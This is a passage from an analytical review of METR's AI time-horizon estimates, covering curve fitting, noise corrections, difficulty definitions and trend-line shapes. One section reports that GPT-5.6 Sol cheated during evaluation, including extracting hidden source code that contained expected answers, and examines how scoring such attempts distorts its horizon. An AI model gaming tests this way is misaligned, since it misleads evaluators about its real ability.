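where $t_i$ is the system's release date and $\bar t$ is the average release date. In the invented series that ran from 2 to 64 minutes over three years, lowering the last horizon by 30% reduces the slope from 1.6 to 1.45 doublings per year. The doubling time rises from 7.5 to 8.3 months. The same error in a system released at the average date would not affect the slope at all.

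The slope also changes if the error grows with task length. Suppose the recorded human time is proportional to the true time raised to the power 0.9. Growth in the logarithm of the horizon then looks 10% slower than it is, and a true doubling time of 131 days appears as 146. This could happen if METR's strongest contractors did the hardest tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) lacked the data to test for this bias and asked METR for it.

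### Six horizons for one system

Barry's note focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon at the time. No task in the suite takes people more than 30 hours, so there are few results beyond the model's horizon to constrain the curve.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Doublings below METR's figure |
|---|---|---|
| METR's method | 11 h 59 min | – |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h | 0.4 |
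| Same steepness for all systems | about 8 h 20 min | 0.5 |
| Correction for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | 0.7 |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 0.7 |
| Private tasks only, with noise correction | 5 h 20 min | 1.2 |

METR's confidence intervals extend about a factor of two in each direction, so all but the last of these values fall within that range. But every alternative lowers the estimate, and most of them affect older systems less, a pattern that random error would not produce.

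### Failures on easy tasks

For the table's second row, Barry changed Opus 4.6's results on the shortest tasks to a perfect score. This improves the results, yet the 50% horizon falls by three hours. The 80% horizon almost doubles, to over two hours.

This happens because METR's curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, while real systems sometimes fail them. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, compared with 0.7 for a failure where it predicts 50%. A few failures on very short tasks therefore make the best-fitting curve much flatter. Most tasks are shorter than a strong system's horizon, and a flatter curve can match the high pass rate on those tasks only if it crosses 50% at a longer task length.

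The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 also flattened every curve. Its software included a regularization term, a penalty on large values of $\beta^2$ that analysts sometimes use to stabilize a fit. The penalty tended to raise the horizons of strong systems and lower those of weak ones, which made growth look faster. Suppose one system passes 90% of two-hour tasks and another passes 10%. With a steepness of 1, the first has a horizon of 18 hours and the second 13 minutes. With a steepness of 0.8, the first rises to 31 hours and the second falls to 8 minutes, so the gap between them grows from 6.3 doublings to 7.9. METR's actual error was smaller, since correcting it lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, which is at most a third of a doubling.

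Barry also tried eleven alternatives to METR's curve, including one that levels off at 99.5%, some that approach certainty more slowly, and a rolling average, which fits no equation. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons differed across the curves by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2.

He then compared the curves by cross-validation, leaving out one task family at a time. A logistic curve with one steepness for all systems scored best on both squared error and log-likelihood. METR's own curve and several others did almost as well, so the comparison gives only a mild reason to prefer 8 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours. It also weakens the evidence that reliability is falling behind, since estimating a separate steepness for each system seems to add more noise than information.

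### A handful of long tasks

*How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that determined the leading horizons of 2025. One or two extra successes on those tasks could raise a system's horizon considerably.

The private-only row of the table shows how much such tasks can affect a system's horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of long research-engineering problems. Removing the public tasks changes most systems' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%. On each of four RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.6 passed 86% to 100% of its attempts, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5.

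Barry concludes that the high scores are probably genuine, and that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can change a horizon. Opus 4.6 may have seen these tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry found no sign of memorization in simple checks. The RE-Bench tasks are optimization problems, and Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other problems of this kind.

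Scoring can have a much larger effect. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public system it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the system extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depends on what METR does with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
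| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Discard | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count as success | over 270 h | none reported |

None of the three treatments measures what the system could have done honestly. If it cheats on a task it could have solved, counting the attempt as a failure underestimates its ability. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the system did not do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

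The highest estimate is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, which is more than a year and a half of progress at 131 days per doubling. Some systems cheat much more than others, so the choice of scoring rule affects their estimates by different amounts and can change the slope.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading systems, partly from OpenAI's other benchmark results and partly from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to assess one system, but using that judgement as evidence for the trend would be circular.

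### Errors in the human times

METR's fit treats human times as exact. Barry estimated from tasks with several timings that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The factor is four for experts' estimates.

Some tasks look long only because their recorded times are too high, and such errors are most common among the longest tasks. A system that passes these tasks gets too much credit, which raises the 50% horizons of the strongest systems. Noise also flattens the curve, which lowers 80% horizons. When Barry capped all human times at eight hours as a simple check, recent 50% horizons fell by 10% to 15%.

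The larger correction in the table comes from SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), a method that estimates the effect of existing noise by adding more. Barry created 200 data sets at each of several levels of extra noise and recalculated the horizons. He then fitted the curve

$$\frac{h(\lambda)}{h(0)} = e^{c\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the amount of added noise, with 1 equal to the noise already present. Setting $\lambda$ to −1 gives an estimate for data without noise. For Opus 4.6, one extra dose multiplies the horizon by about 1.57 on average, so the correction divides 12 hours by 1.57.

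The extrapolation is fragile because no data exist for negative amounts of added noise. In the simulations for Opus 4.6, the effect of adding extra noise ranged from none to a 150% increase. Barry could not rule out any true correction between 0% and 60%. For systems before Opus 4.5, he found no substantial effect on the 50% horizon.

With one steepness for all systems, SIMEX lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. That is close to the corrected result of METR's method. The two changes therefore seem to remove much of the same distortion, and adding their effects would count it twice.

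SIMEX also assumes that recorded times scatter around the true ones. If an expert writes down eight hours for each of a group of similar tasks, the true times instead scatter around the recorded one. Zhao shows that, for a quantity related to the horizon, adding noise produces the same rising curve in this case and SIMEX corrects too much.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published in November 2026, tests how these uncertainties affect the trend. Including them widened the confidence intervals of individual horizons by 14%, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This is partly because counting failed attempts raised all systems' horizons by similar proportions, with the most affected horizon gaining only 0.2 doublings more than the least affected.

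### What an 80% horizon should mean

Tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system. According to METR's results page, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

An 80% horizon can therefore mean two things, which Moss (2026) distinguishes in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. The typical horizon is the task length at which a system has an 80% chance of passing a task of average difficulty. The marginal horizon is the length at which it passes 80% of attempts across all tasks of that length.

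Suppose half the tasks of a given length are easier than average by 3 units of log-odds and half are harder by the same amount. A system with an 80% chance of passing a task of average difficulty passes 99% of attempts on the easy tasks and 17% on the hard ones, or 58% overall. The tasks would have to be much shorter for the system to pass 80% overall. At 50% the two definitions agree, because the gains on easy tasks cancel the losses on hard ones.

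Moss fitted an item response model that gives each task its own difficulty, and argued that METR reports typical horizons, which overstate practical ability roughly tenfold. A member of METR's team replied that its method is closer to the marginal definition, because the curve at one hour reflects every attempt at every one-hour task, easy or hard. Barry agreed. METR's equation has no separate term for difficulty, so differences in difficulty flatten the fitted curve. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR computes typical horizons, but doubted that its curve gives marginal horizons either.

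The estimates still differ. For the newest system in Moss's data, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's typical horizon was about 110 minutes and his marginal horizon was 5 minutes. Barry had built a similar statistical model, also using the marginal definition, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

Barry suspects that the difference comes from the tasks without human timings. Moss included these tasks, which have only experts' time estimates, when measuring how much difficulty varies, so errors in the estimates count as real variation. When calculating the horizons, Barry used only tasks that people had completed. Both accept that the marginal definition is better for predicting success on a random task, but its value depends on human times that METR often does not have.

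If difficulty varies equally at all task lengths, switching definitions divides every horizon by the same factor, which leaves the doubling time unchanged but still shifts forecast dates. A fall from 110 minutes to 5 minutes is 4.5 doublings, or 19 months at Moss's estimate of 4.3 months per doubling. Moss says the effect on forecasts is no more than about a year, but in the post's straight-line forecast the 80% horizon reaches one month in October 2030 instead of February 2029.

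### Whether human time measures difficulty

METR's curve also assumes that a doubling of human time always has the same effect on a system's odds, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 with METR's results for 26 systems. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smooth pieces:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 \ell)$$

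Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of system $j$. The function $f$, which is the same for all systems, converts human time into difficulty for an AI system.

A fuller version lets each task's difficulty deviate from $f$ and lets tasks in the same family share part of that deviation. It also allows for agreement between repeated attempts at the same task. The attempts all pass or all fail in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent. Extra attempts at the same task therefore add less information than independent attempts would. This version averages over the differences in difficulty to calculate horizons, as Moss recommends.

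The estimated $f$ is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks in the flat region are about equally difficult for AI systems, although some take people fifteen times as long as others. A system whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A flat region can make steady progress look like a burst. Suppose ability rises by one unit every six months, and each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty outside the flat region but only 0.2 inside it. The horizon then rises from 2 to 30 minutes in less than five months. Outside the flat region, the same 15-fold increase would take almost two years.

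Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves by dividing the task families into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. They scored the predictions using four measures of error and three ways of weighting tasks, which gives twelve scores. The logistic curve with a shared steepness beat METR's own curve on eleven of the twelve, and both spline versions beat that logistic curve on all twelve.

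Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 period. Some of their new horizons lie outside METR's 95% intervals. But for most individual systems, the improvement in prediction was too small to distinguish from chance. The curves for the strongest systems hardly changed, so the reanalysis mainly affects the middle of the series.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities $\alpha_j$, using two constants to put them on the same scale as the logarithms of METR's horizons. The two series were almost identical ($R^2 = 0.996$, where 1 is a perfect match), and METR's horizons were visibly closer to these abilities than to the horizons from the new method. The constants can only shift and stretch a series, so the match is evidence that the two series have nearly the same shape. METR's chart may be a better record of ability on a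 log-odds scale than of the task lengths that systems can handle.

On this reading, the straight line on METR's chart shows that ability has risen steadily. Converting ability into minutes, and so into doublings, is accurate only where $f$ is straight. Nguyen and Fithian describe the exponential growth as "entirely empirical" and do not dispute it. Their equations do not include release dates.

The link between human time and difficulty is weaker in some other fields. METR found a low correlation between human time and success on video-understanding tasks. In its January note on limitations, METR reports that time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

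### What the curve cannot reveal about failure

Some researchers have used success curves to study how systems fail during a task. They estimate a hazard, the chance of a fatal mistake in the next minute of human-equivalent work if none has occurred so far. A constant hazard would give each system a half-life, like a radioactive substance. A system with a 12-hour horizon would then succeed on 99% of ten-minute tasks, whereas METR's logistic curve with Opus 4.6's steepness puts the 99% horizon at about 22 seconds.

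Zhao writes that Toby Ord first proposed a constant hazard but later concluded from better-fitting curves that the hazard declines as a task goes on. In a November 2026 preprint, Zhao argues that the curves cannot support that conclusion because they combine tasks of different difficulty.

Suppose a system has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one, and that half the tasks of every length are hard. The hazard is constant within each task. The system passes 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. Treating these as stages of a single task gives a failure rate of 30% in the first hour, 24% in the second and 19% in the third. The rate appears to fall because easy tasks make up a larger share of the successes as task length increases.

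Zhao proves a general version of this result. In a standard statistical model where tasks differ in difficulty, a logistic success curve with steepness $\beta$ is compatible with any within-task shape $k$ of at least $\beta$. The hazard declines during a task if $k$ is below 1, stays constant if $k$ equals 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. Opus 4.6's steepness is about 0.61, so its curve is compatible with all three, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

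Repeated attempts at the same task add information. If the hazard is constant, passing a one-hour task twice is as hard as passing a two-hour task once, so the curve for two successes in a row is the ordinary success curve with all task lengths halved. More generally, the lengths shrink by a factor of $2^{1/k}$. Zhao estimates a factor of about 1.45 for Opus 4.6, which suggests that the hazard rises during a task.

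No system's interval pointed clearly to a declining hazard in any of the main analyses. In METR's original data, the intervals for all five leading systems pointed to a rising hazard. In the enlarged suite, the result depended on the human times. The intervals for nine of ten leading systems pointed to a rising hazard when all tasks were included, but none did when only tasks that people had completed were included.

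These results also hold only if a long task behaves like a short one that continues for longer. If long tasks instead involve harder kinds of work, the same pattern could appear without any change in the hazard during a task. To check this, Zhao proposes testing systems on the same task at several lengths. METR's 50% horizon does not depend on which explanation is right, since it only summarizes how success varies between tasks. But a horizon that doubles every few months does not show that systems are getting better at avoiding or correcting mistakes as they work.

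### Longer tasks

METR's series on the 228 tasks ended with Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September relied on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer results for public systems.

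According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. It finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but AI systems are weaker on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked AI systems to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

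The older suite lacked results beyond the newest systems' horizons, and longer tasks provide them. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty may change beyond the current range. Another flat region there, where difficulty barely rises with human time, could make horizons leap with little change in ability, while a steep region could make steady progress look like a stall. Human timings are also scarcest for long tasks. By Barry's rough count, people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks in the older suite.

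## Straight, broken or curved: the shape of the trend line

After estimating each system's time horizon, the analyst must choose what kind of line to fit to the horizons. METR fits a straight line to their logarithms, which assumes that the doubling time never changes. Forecasts differ a great deal even among straight lines, and much more when the line can bend. For example, METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours. On a straight line with a doubling time of four months, the horizon would double six times in two years and reach 768 hours, or about four and a half working months. With a doubling time of seven months, it would double 3.4 times and reach 129 hours, a little over three working weeks.

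### What each shape assumes

In these equations, $t$ is the date in years and $y$ is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon, so adding 1 to $y$ doubles the horizon.

| Shape | Equation | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | $y = a + bt$ | Constant |
| Two-part | $y = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\,t-\tau)$ | Change once, at date $\tau$ |
| Quadratic | $y = a + bt + ct^2$ | Rise by the same number every year |
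| Exponential | $y = a + be^{ct}$ | Rise by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | $y = a + \dfrac{b}{t_0 - t}$ | Rise without limit as date $t_0$ approaches |
| Sigmoid | $y = a + \dfrac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_m)}}$ | Rise until date $t_m$, then fall towards zero |

Simple assumptions about research lead to some of these shapes. Let $h$ be the horizon in hours. If progress is proportional to the level already reached, then $dh/dt = kh$, and the logarithm of $h$ follows a straight line. If better systems also speed up research, so that $dh/dt = kh^2$, then $h$ follows a hyperbola and becomes infinite on a fixed date, so the equation must fail before then. If progress slows as $h$ nears a ceiling $H$, so that $dh/dt = kh(1-h/H)$, then $h$ follows a sigmoid.

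The next table illustrates each shape with invented numbers. All six curves are at 12 hours today and are currently rising at three doublings a year. The two-part line doubled every seven months until a year ago. On the quadratic, exponential and hyperbolic curves, the number of doublings per year is currently increasing at a rate of one per year. The sigmoid is rising at its fastest today and has a ceiling of 384 hours.

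| Shape | Two years ago | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 11 min | 12 h | 96 h | 768 h |
| Two-part | 27 min | 12 h | 96 h | 768 h |
| Quadratic | 45 min | 12 h | 136 h | 3,072 h |
| Exponential | 35 min | 12 h | 142 h | 4,400 h |
| Hyperbolic | 32 min | 12 h | 146 h | 6,144 h |
| Sigmoid | 40 min | 12 h | 77 h | 216 h |

Excluding the straight line, the curves' values for two years ago differ by a factor of only 1.6, while their values for two years from now differ by a factor of 28. METR's intervals for single horizons often extend a factor of two in each direction, so measurements from two years ago could hardly distinguish between the curves.

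### Two meanings of "exponential"

When METR writes that time horizons grow exponentially, it means that the hours do, and the logarithm is a straight line. An exponential fitted to the logarithm is a much stronger claim. Converting it back to hours gives

$$h = 2^{\,a + be^{ct}}, \qquad \text{doubling time} = \frac{1}{bc\,e^{ct}}$$

The doubling time shrinks by a constant percentage every year. In the table's example, it falls from 4 months today to 2.9 months in a year and 2.1 months in two years. Measured in hours, a quadratic also grows faster than an exponential, because any line that bends upwards on a logarithmic scale has a shrinking doubling time.

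"Linear" is just as ambiguous. In its original study, METR used it for a line that adds the same number of minutes every year, and found that this fit much worse than an exponential curve. Other analysts use "linear" for a straight line through the logarithms, which is what METR calls exponential. A reader who misses this could conclude that two studies disagree when they have fitted the same curve.

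### Judging shapes by what they predict

A close fit to past results is weak evidence that a trend line has the right shape. Suppose developers release six systems at six-month intervals, with horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8, 32 and 128 minutes. These are 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 doublings of the first horizon, so the pace doubles after the fourth system. A straight line fitted to all six doubling counts still has an $R^2$ of 0.97.

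Cross-validation by date is a harder test. Here an analyst fits three shapes to the first four systems to predict the fifth, then to the first five to predict the sixth:

| Shape | Fifth system (actual: 5) | Sixth system (actual: 7) | Typical error | Forecast two years after the sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4 | 5.8 | 1.10 | 11.9 |
| Quadratic | 4 | 6.8 | 0.72 | 18.2 |
| Two-part | 4 | 7 | 0.71 | 15 |

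The typical error is the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error. None of the shapes predicts the change of pace, because the first four systems lie on a perfectly straight line. Once the fifth system is added, the straight line adjusts too slowly and has a clearly larger error than the other two shapes. The broken and curved lines have nearly the same error, although their forecasts for two years later differ by a factor of about nine.

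The most thorough application of this test to real results is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It uses four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizons from the enlarged task suite;
- an index of mathematical ability, built from results on individual questions in several mathematics benchmarks;
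- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming.

Epoch AI built the last two with item response theory. For WeirdML, it also corrected for guessing and for questions with a maximum score below 100%. For example, if guessing earns 25% and the best possible score is 85%, a raw score of 40% becomes $(40-25)/(85-25) = 25$%.

The study prepared each data set in four ways. One version kept only systems that set a record on release, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A third listed the best result to date for each day. The fourth joined successive records with straight lines, so that a burst of frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

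Epoch AI fitted eight shapes to every version. Five were a straight line, a quadratic, an exponential, a hyperbola and a line with at most one break. The other three were a power law, $y = a + b(t+t_0)^p$ with $p$ above 1; a line whose slope grows slowly, $y = a + t(b + c\ln t)$; and a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning systems and one for the rest. Developers train reasoning systems to work through a problem in writing before answering. The first was OpenAI's o1-preview, in September 2024.

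To test the eight shapes' predictions, Epoch AI first fitted them to data up to a cutoff between January 2024 and January 2025, depending on the measure. It compared the predictions with later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It calculated errors for the next result and for all results within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had decided beforehand to use the six-month period as the main comparison, because a shorter period is barely a forecast and a longer one leaves too few results to check.

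Epoch AI then checked whether the ranking depended on a few observations by dropping one release at a time or, in the daily data, one block containing 10% of the days. Any shape that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reduced data sets joined a group of "best-performing" shapes. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

On three of the four measures, the study found strong evidence that progress had sped up rather than followed a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Separate lines for reasoning and other systems performed best across these three. Reasoning systems started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But on each measure, several upward-bending curves also performed well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The broad conclusions held under all four ways of preparing the data.

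WeirdML V2 was the exception, because a single straight line fit its results best. The benchmark allows a system only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. But the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning systems appeared, so the analysis had little power to detect a break. The result is compatible with either steady progress or a speed-up that the early data are too short to reveal.

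The "acceleration" in this study could be a single past speed-up or one that is still continuing. If the two-line description is right, progress moved to a faster pace and has stayed there, so the doubling time is constant again. The quadratic, exponential and hyperbolic curves imply further speed-ups. In the invented forecasts that start from 12 hours, the two-line description gives 768 hours, while the curves give between 3,000 and 6,000.

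The study's design also limits what it could find. Epoch AI constrained its curved shapes to be straight or bend upwards, so only the two broken-line shapes could show a slowdown. The two-line shape benefits from hindsight, because an analyst in early 2024 would not have known to group reasoning systems separately. The label "reasoning" also covers several changes that happened within a few months, including more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The prediction test cannot show which of these changes raised the pace.

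The three measures that show acceleration also focus on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train systems with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

### Four trajectories through the same results

Moss instead compared shapes by modelling how ability changes over time within his item response analysis. The analysis is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior, which is a range of plausible values for each unknown number, and uses the data to narrow that range. He tried a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a saturating curve (a sigmoid with a ceiling on ability). The newest system in his data was GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

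All four fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting omitted results differed by at most about 6 points on a logarithmic scale, and their predicted probabilities were almost equally accurate. Their forecasts of when the 50% horizon will reach two milestones differ much more:

| Trajectory | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
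| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss included 125 years because he associates it with the automated coder in forecasts by the AI Futures group. The straight line and the quadratic reach the first milestone ten months apart and the second more than two and a half years apart. Moss acknowledges that the intervals are also too narrow, because he treated the human times for tasks as exact.

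The near-tie is consistent with Epoch AI's finding because the two tests measure different kinds of prediction. Leave-one-out scores of this kind usually omit one result at a time, such as one system's record on one task. The system's other results still indicate its ability, so the score depends little on the curve that connects systems over time. Epoch AI omitted everything after a given date, so its predictions had to come from the curve.

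Moss's estimates also favour acceleration in one respect. The power law can describe growth slower or faster than exponential, and he found no support for slower growth. The saturating curve fits about as well because most of its slowdown can fall in the future, where there are no results to test it against.

A member of METR's team objected that these curves would probably fit the results since 2019 less well, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly upward-bending power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then repeated the analysis with METR's older results included. The scores of the four shapes still differed by only about 3 points, but he saw a kink that a single smooth curve did not fit well. He did not fit a two-part line, although the kink suggests one.

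He also tried an equation in which ability becomes infinite on a particular date. The estimate of that date stayed where the prior had put it, so the results contained practically no information about the date. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on human reliability, likewise concludes that METR's measure does not yet give much support to this kind of growth. METR's original study found that a hyperbola fitted much worse than an exponential, but its data ended in March 2025.

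### A sigmoid that bends in June 2025

The case for a slowdown comes from Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint from February. They took the 15 record-setting systems in METR's original series, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted a sigmoid to the horizons themselves instead of their logarithms:

$$h = \frac{H}{1+e^{-k(t-t_m)}}$$

The date $t_m$ is the inflection point, when growth in minutes per month is fastest. They estimated it as 6 June 2025, which had already passed. METR had argued that a sigmoid would put the inflection far in the future.

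The curve implies a low ceiling. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, and METR measured time horizons of 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July. If the curve was at roughly 105 minutes at its inflection point in June, its ceiling is about 3.5 hours.

As in Poisson regression, fitting the raw values gives the largest ones most of the influence. For small errors,

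$$(h_i - \hat h_i)^2 \approx \hat h_i^{\,2}\,(\ln h_i - \ln \hat h_i)^2$$

where $\hat h_i$ is the value on the curve. The same proportional error therefore counts in proportion to the square of the horizon. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, has about 350 times the weight of GPT-4o, at 9 minutes. Around 90% of the total weight falls on the four newest systems, which came out within seven months of each other.

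This is not reasonable here, because METR did not measure the newest horizons best. Its interval runs from 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for the original GPT-4. The proportional uncertainty is similar, but the uncertainty in minutes is about 40 times larger for the newer system, so logarithms suit this pattern of error much better.

A small calculation shows the effect. It fits three curves, in minutes, to nine of the 15 horizons, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

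| Curve | Ceiling | Typical error | Value for GPT-4 (measured: 5.4 min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | None | 9.8 min | 4 min |
| Sigmoid, inflection on 6 June 2025 | 3.5 h | 6.7 min | 0.2 min |
| Sigmoid, inflection in mid-September 2025 | 4.9 h | 6.9 min | 0.9 min |

The sigmoids have smaller errors in minutes, partly because they have an extra adjustable number. But the June sigmoid puts GPT-4's horizon at about 15 seconds, less than a twentieth of the measured value. That error is only five minutes, so it barely affects the fit. In logarithms, it would be more than four doublings, by far the largest error in the table. Moving the inflection three months later barely changes the fit but raises the ceiling by 40%. METR distrusts such curves for the same reason, that small differences can lead to wildly different ceilings when most of the data lie on the rising side.

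Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, equivalent to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, since METR chose its line to minimize errors on a log scale. They also evaluated each curve on the data used to fit it.

Their more interesting argument is that two technologies have driven progress. They multiply a curve for basic ability by a curve for reasoning, which contributes only in systems trained for it:

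$$h = \gamma_1\, b(t)\,\bigl[1 + \gamma_2\, r(t)\bigr]$$

When basic ability ($b$) and reasoning ($r$) are both modelled as sigmoids, $b$ has its inflection point in November 2024 and $r$ in June 2026. The combined curve resembles METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. On this view, the past steady trend came from a series of separate advances, each driving growth as gains from the previous one ran out. Further exponential growth would need another breakthrough of similar size.

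The paper supports this with a theorem about products of evenly spaced sigmoids, which grow exponentially at first and eventually reach a plateau. In between, the growth rate falls each time a component passes its inflection point, so the doubling time can only lengthen. METR's estimated doubling time is instead shorter for the recent period, at 89 days since 2024 compared with 196 days for the whole period since 2019. The equation Ge and colleagues fitted to the data is more flexible than the one in the theorem, because its reasoning term starts to contribute partway through and can produce a temporary speed-up.

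Ge and colleagues also report that the version with two exponentials fits far worse than the one with two sigmoids, with a mean squared error of 2,875 instead of 204. This is weak evidence against exponential growth, because they chose these fits to match passes and failures on individual tasks, not to minimize errors in minutes. If $\gamma_2$ is close to zero, the two-exponential equation reduces to METR's exponential, which scored 340, so a fit chosen to minimize errors in minutes could have scored about 340 or better.

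### The sigmoid against later results

Measured horizons soon exceeded the 3.5-hour ceiling, and one had done so before the preprint appeared. In December 2025, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its results page with a horizon of 289 minutes (4.8 hours) on the same tasks. That result alone does not refute the curve, because its 95% interval runs from under 2 hours to 21 hours.

Opus 4.6 followed two weeks after the preprint, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. That estimate used the enlarged task suite, which raised the horizons of some recent models, including GPT-5's by 55%. Raising the ceiling by 55% as well gives about 5.4 hours. Barry's note gives six estimates for Opus 4.6, and only the lowest, 5 hours 20 minutes, falls below this raised ceiling. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June was 11.3 hours, with an interval starting at 5 hours.

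These results are strong evidence against a plateau at 3.5 hours. They do not rule out a higher plateau, and an analyst who refitted the sigmoid today would get a later inflection and a higher ceiling. The two-technology forecast is harder to test, because it diverges from METR's exponential only after July 2026, and METR's series on the 228 tasks ended in May.

The later results were also too high for the old straight line. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher notes that the pace of 2019 to 2025 would have put the longest horizon at somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Only a month after making forecasts for the year, the researcher thought the ones for software engineering were much too conservative.

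Ge and colleagues wrote in the preprint that continuing exponential growth was plausible and that they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of it are. The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still places the inflection in the past and still says the aim is to expose the fragility of such forecasts. Curves that fit the data equally well diverge, which is better evidence that the forecasts are fragile than that growth is not exponential.

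### What it would take to choose a curve

No serious analyst of these measures disputes that capability has grown. There is also strong evidence that growth on software tasks has sped up in recent years. *The Customer Is the Builder* estimates a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, close to METR's 131 and well below the 196 days for the whole period. Epoch AI found acceleration on two other measures. It is less clear how the faster pace should appear on a chart, partly because Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of the time horizon do not always represent equal gains in ability.

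It is unclear whether the pace has settled at a higher level, is still rising, or will eventually reach a ceiling. More data will eventually help, but perhaps not soon. In the invented forecasts, which start from 12 hours, the six shapes give horizons between 77 and 146 hours after one year. The highest is only 1.9 times the lowest, so a single new horizon with METR's usual uncertainty could not reliably identify the right shape. All of these values are also far above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement.

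## Start dates, breakpoints and record-setting systems

An analyst who fits a straight line still has to choose where it starts and which systems it should describe. A later start gives a steeper line if progress has sped up, but it can also do so by chance when progress has been steady, because fewer data points make the slope estimate noisier.

### One series, three starting dates

METR's January 2026 release gives doubling times for three start dates on both its old and enlarged task suites. These figures predate the March correction, which lowered recent horizons and so would lengthen the doubling times somewhat.

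| Start of series | Old suite | Enlarged suite | Growth per year (enlarged suite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

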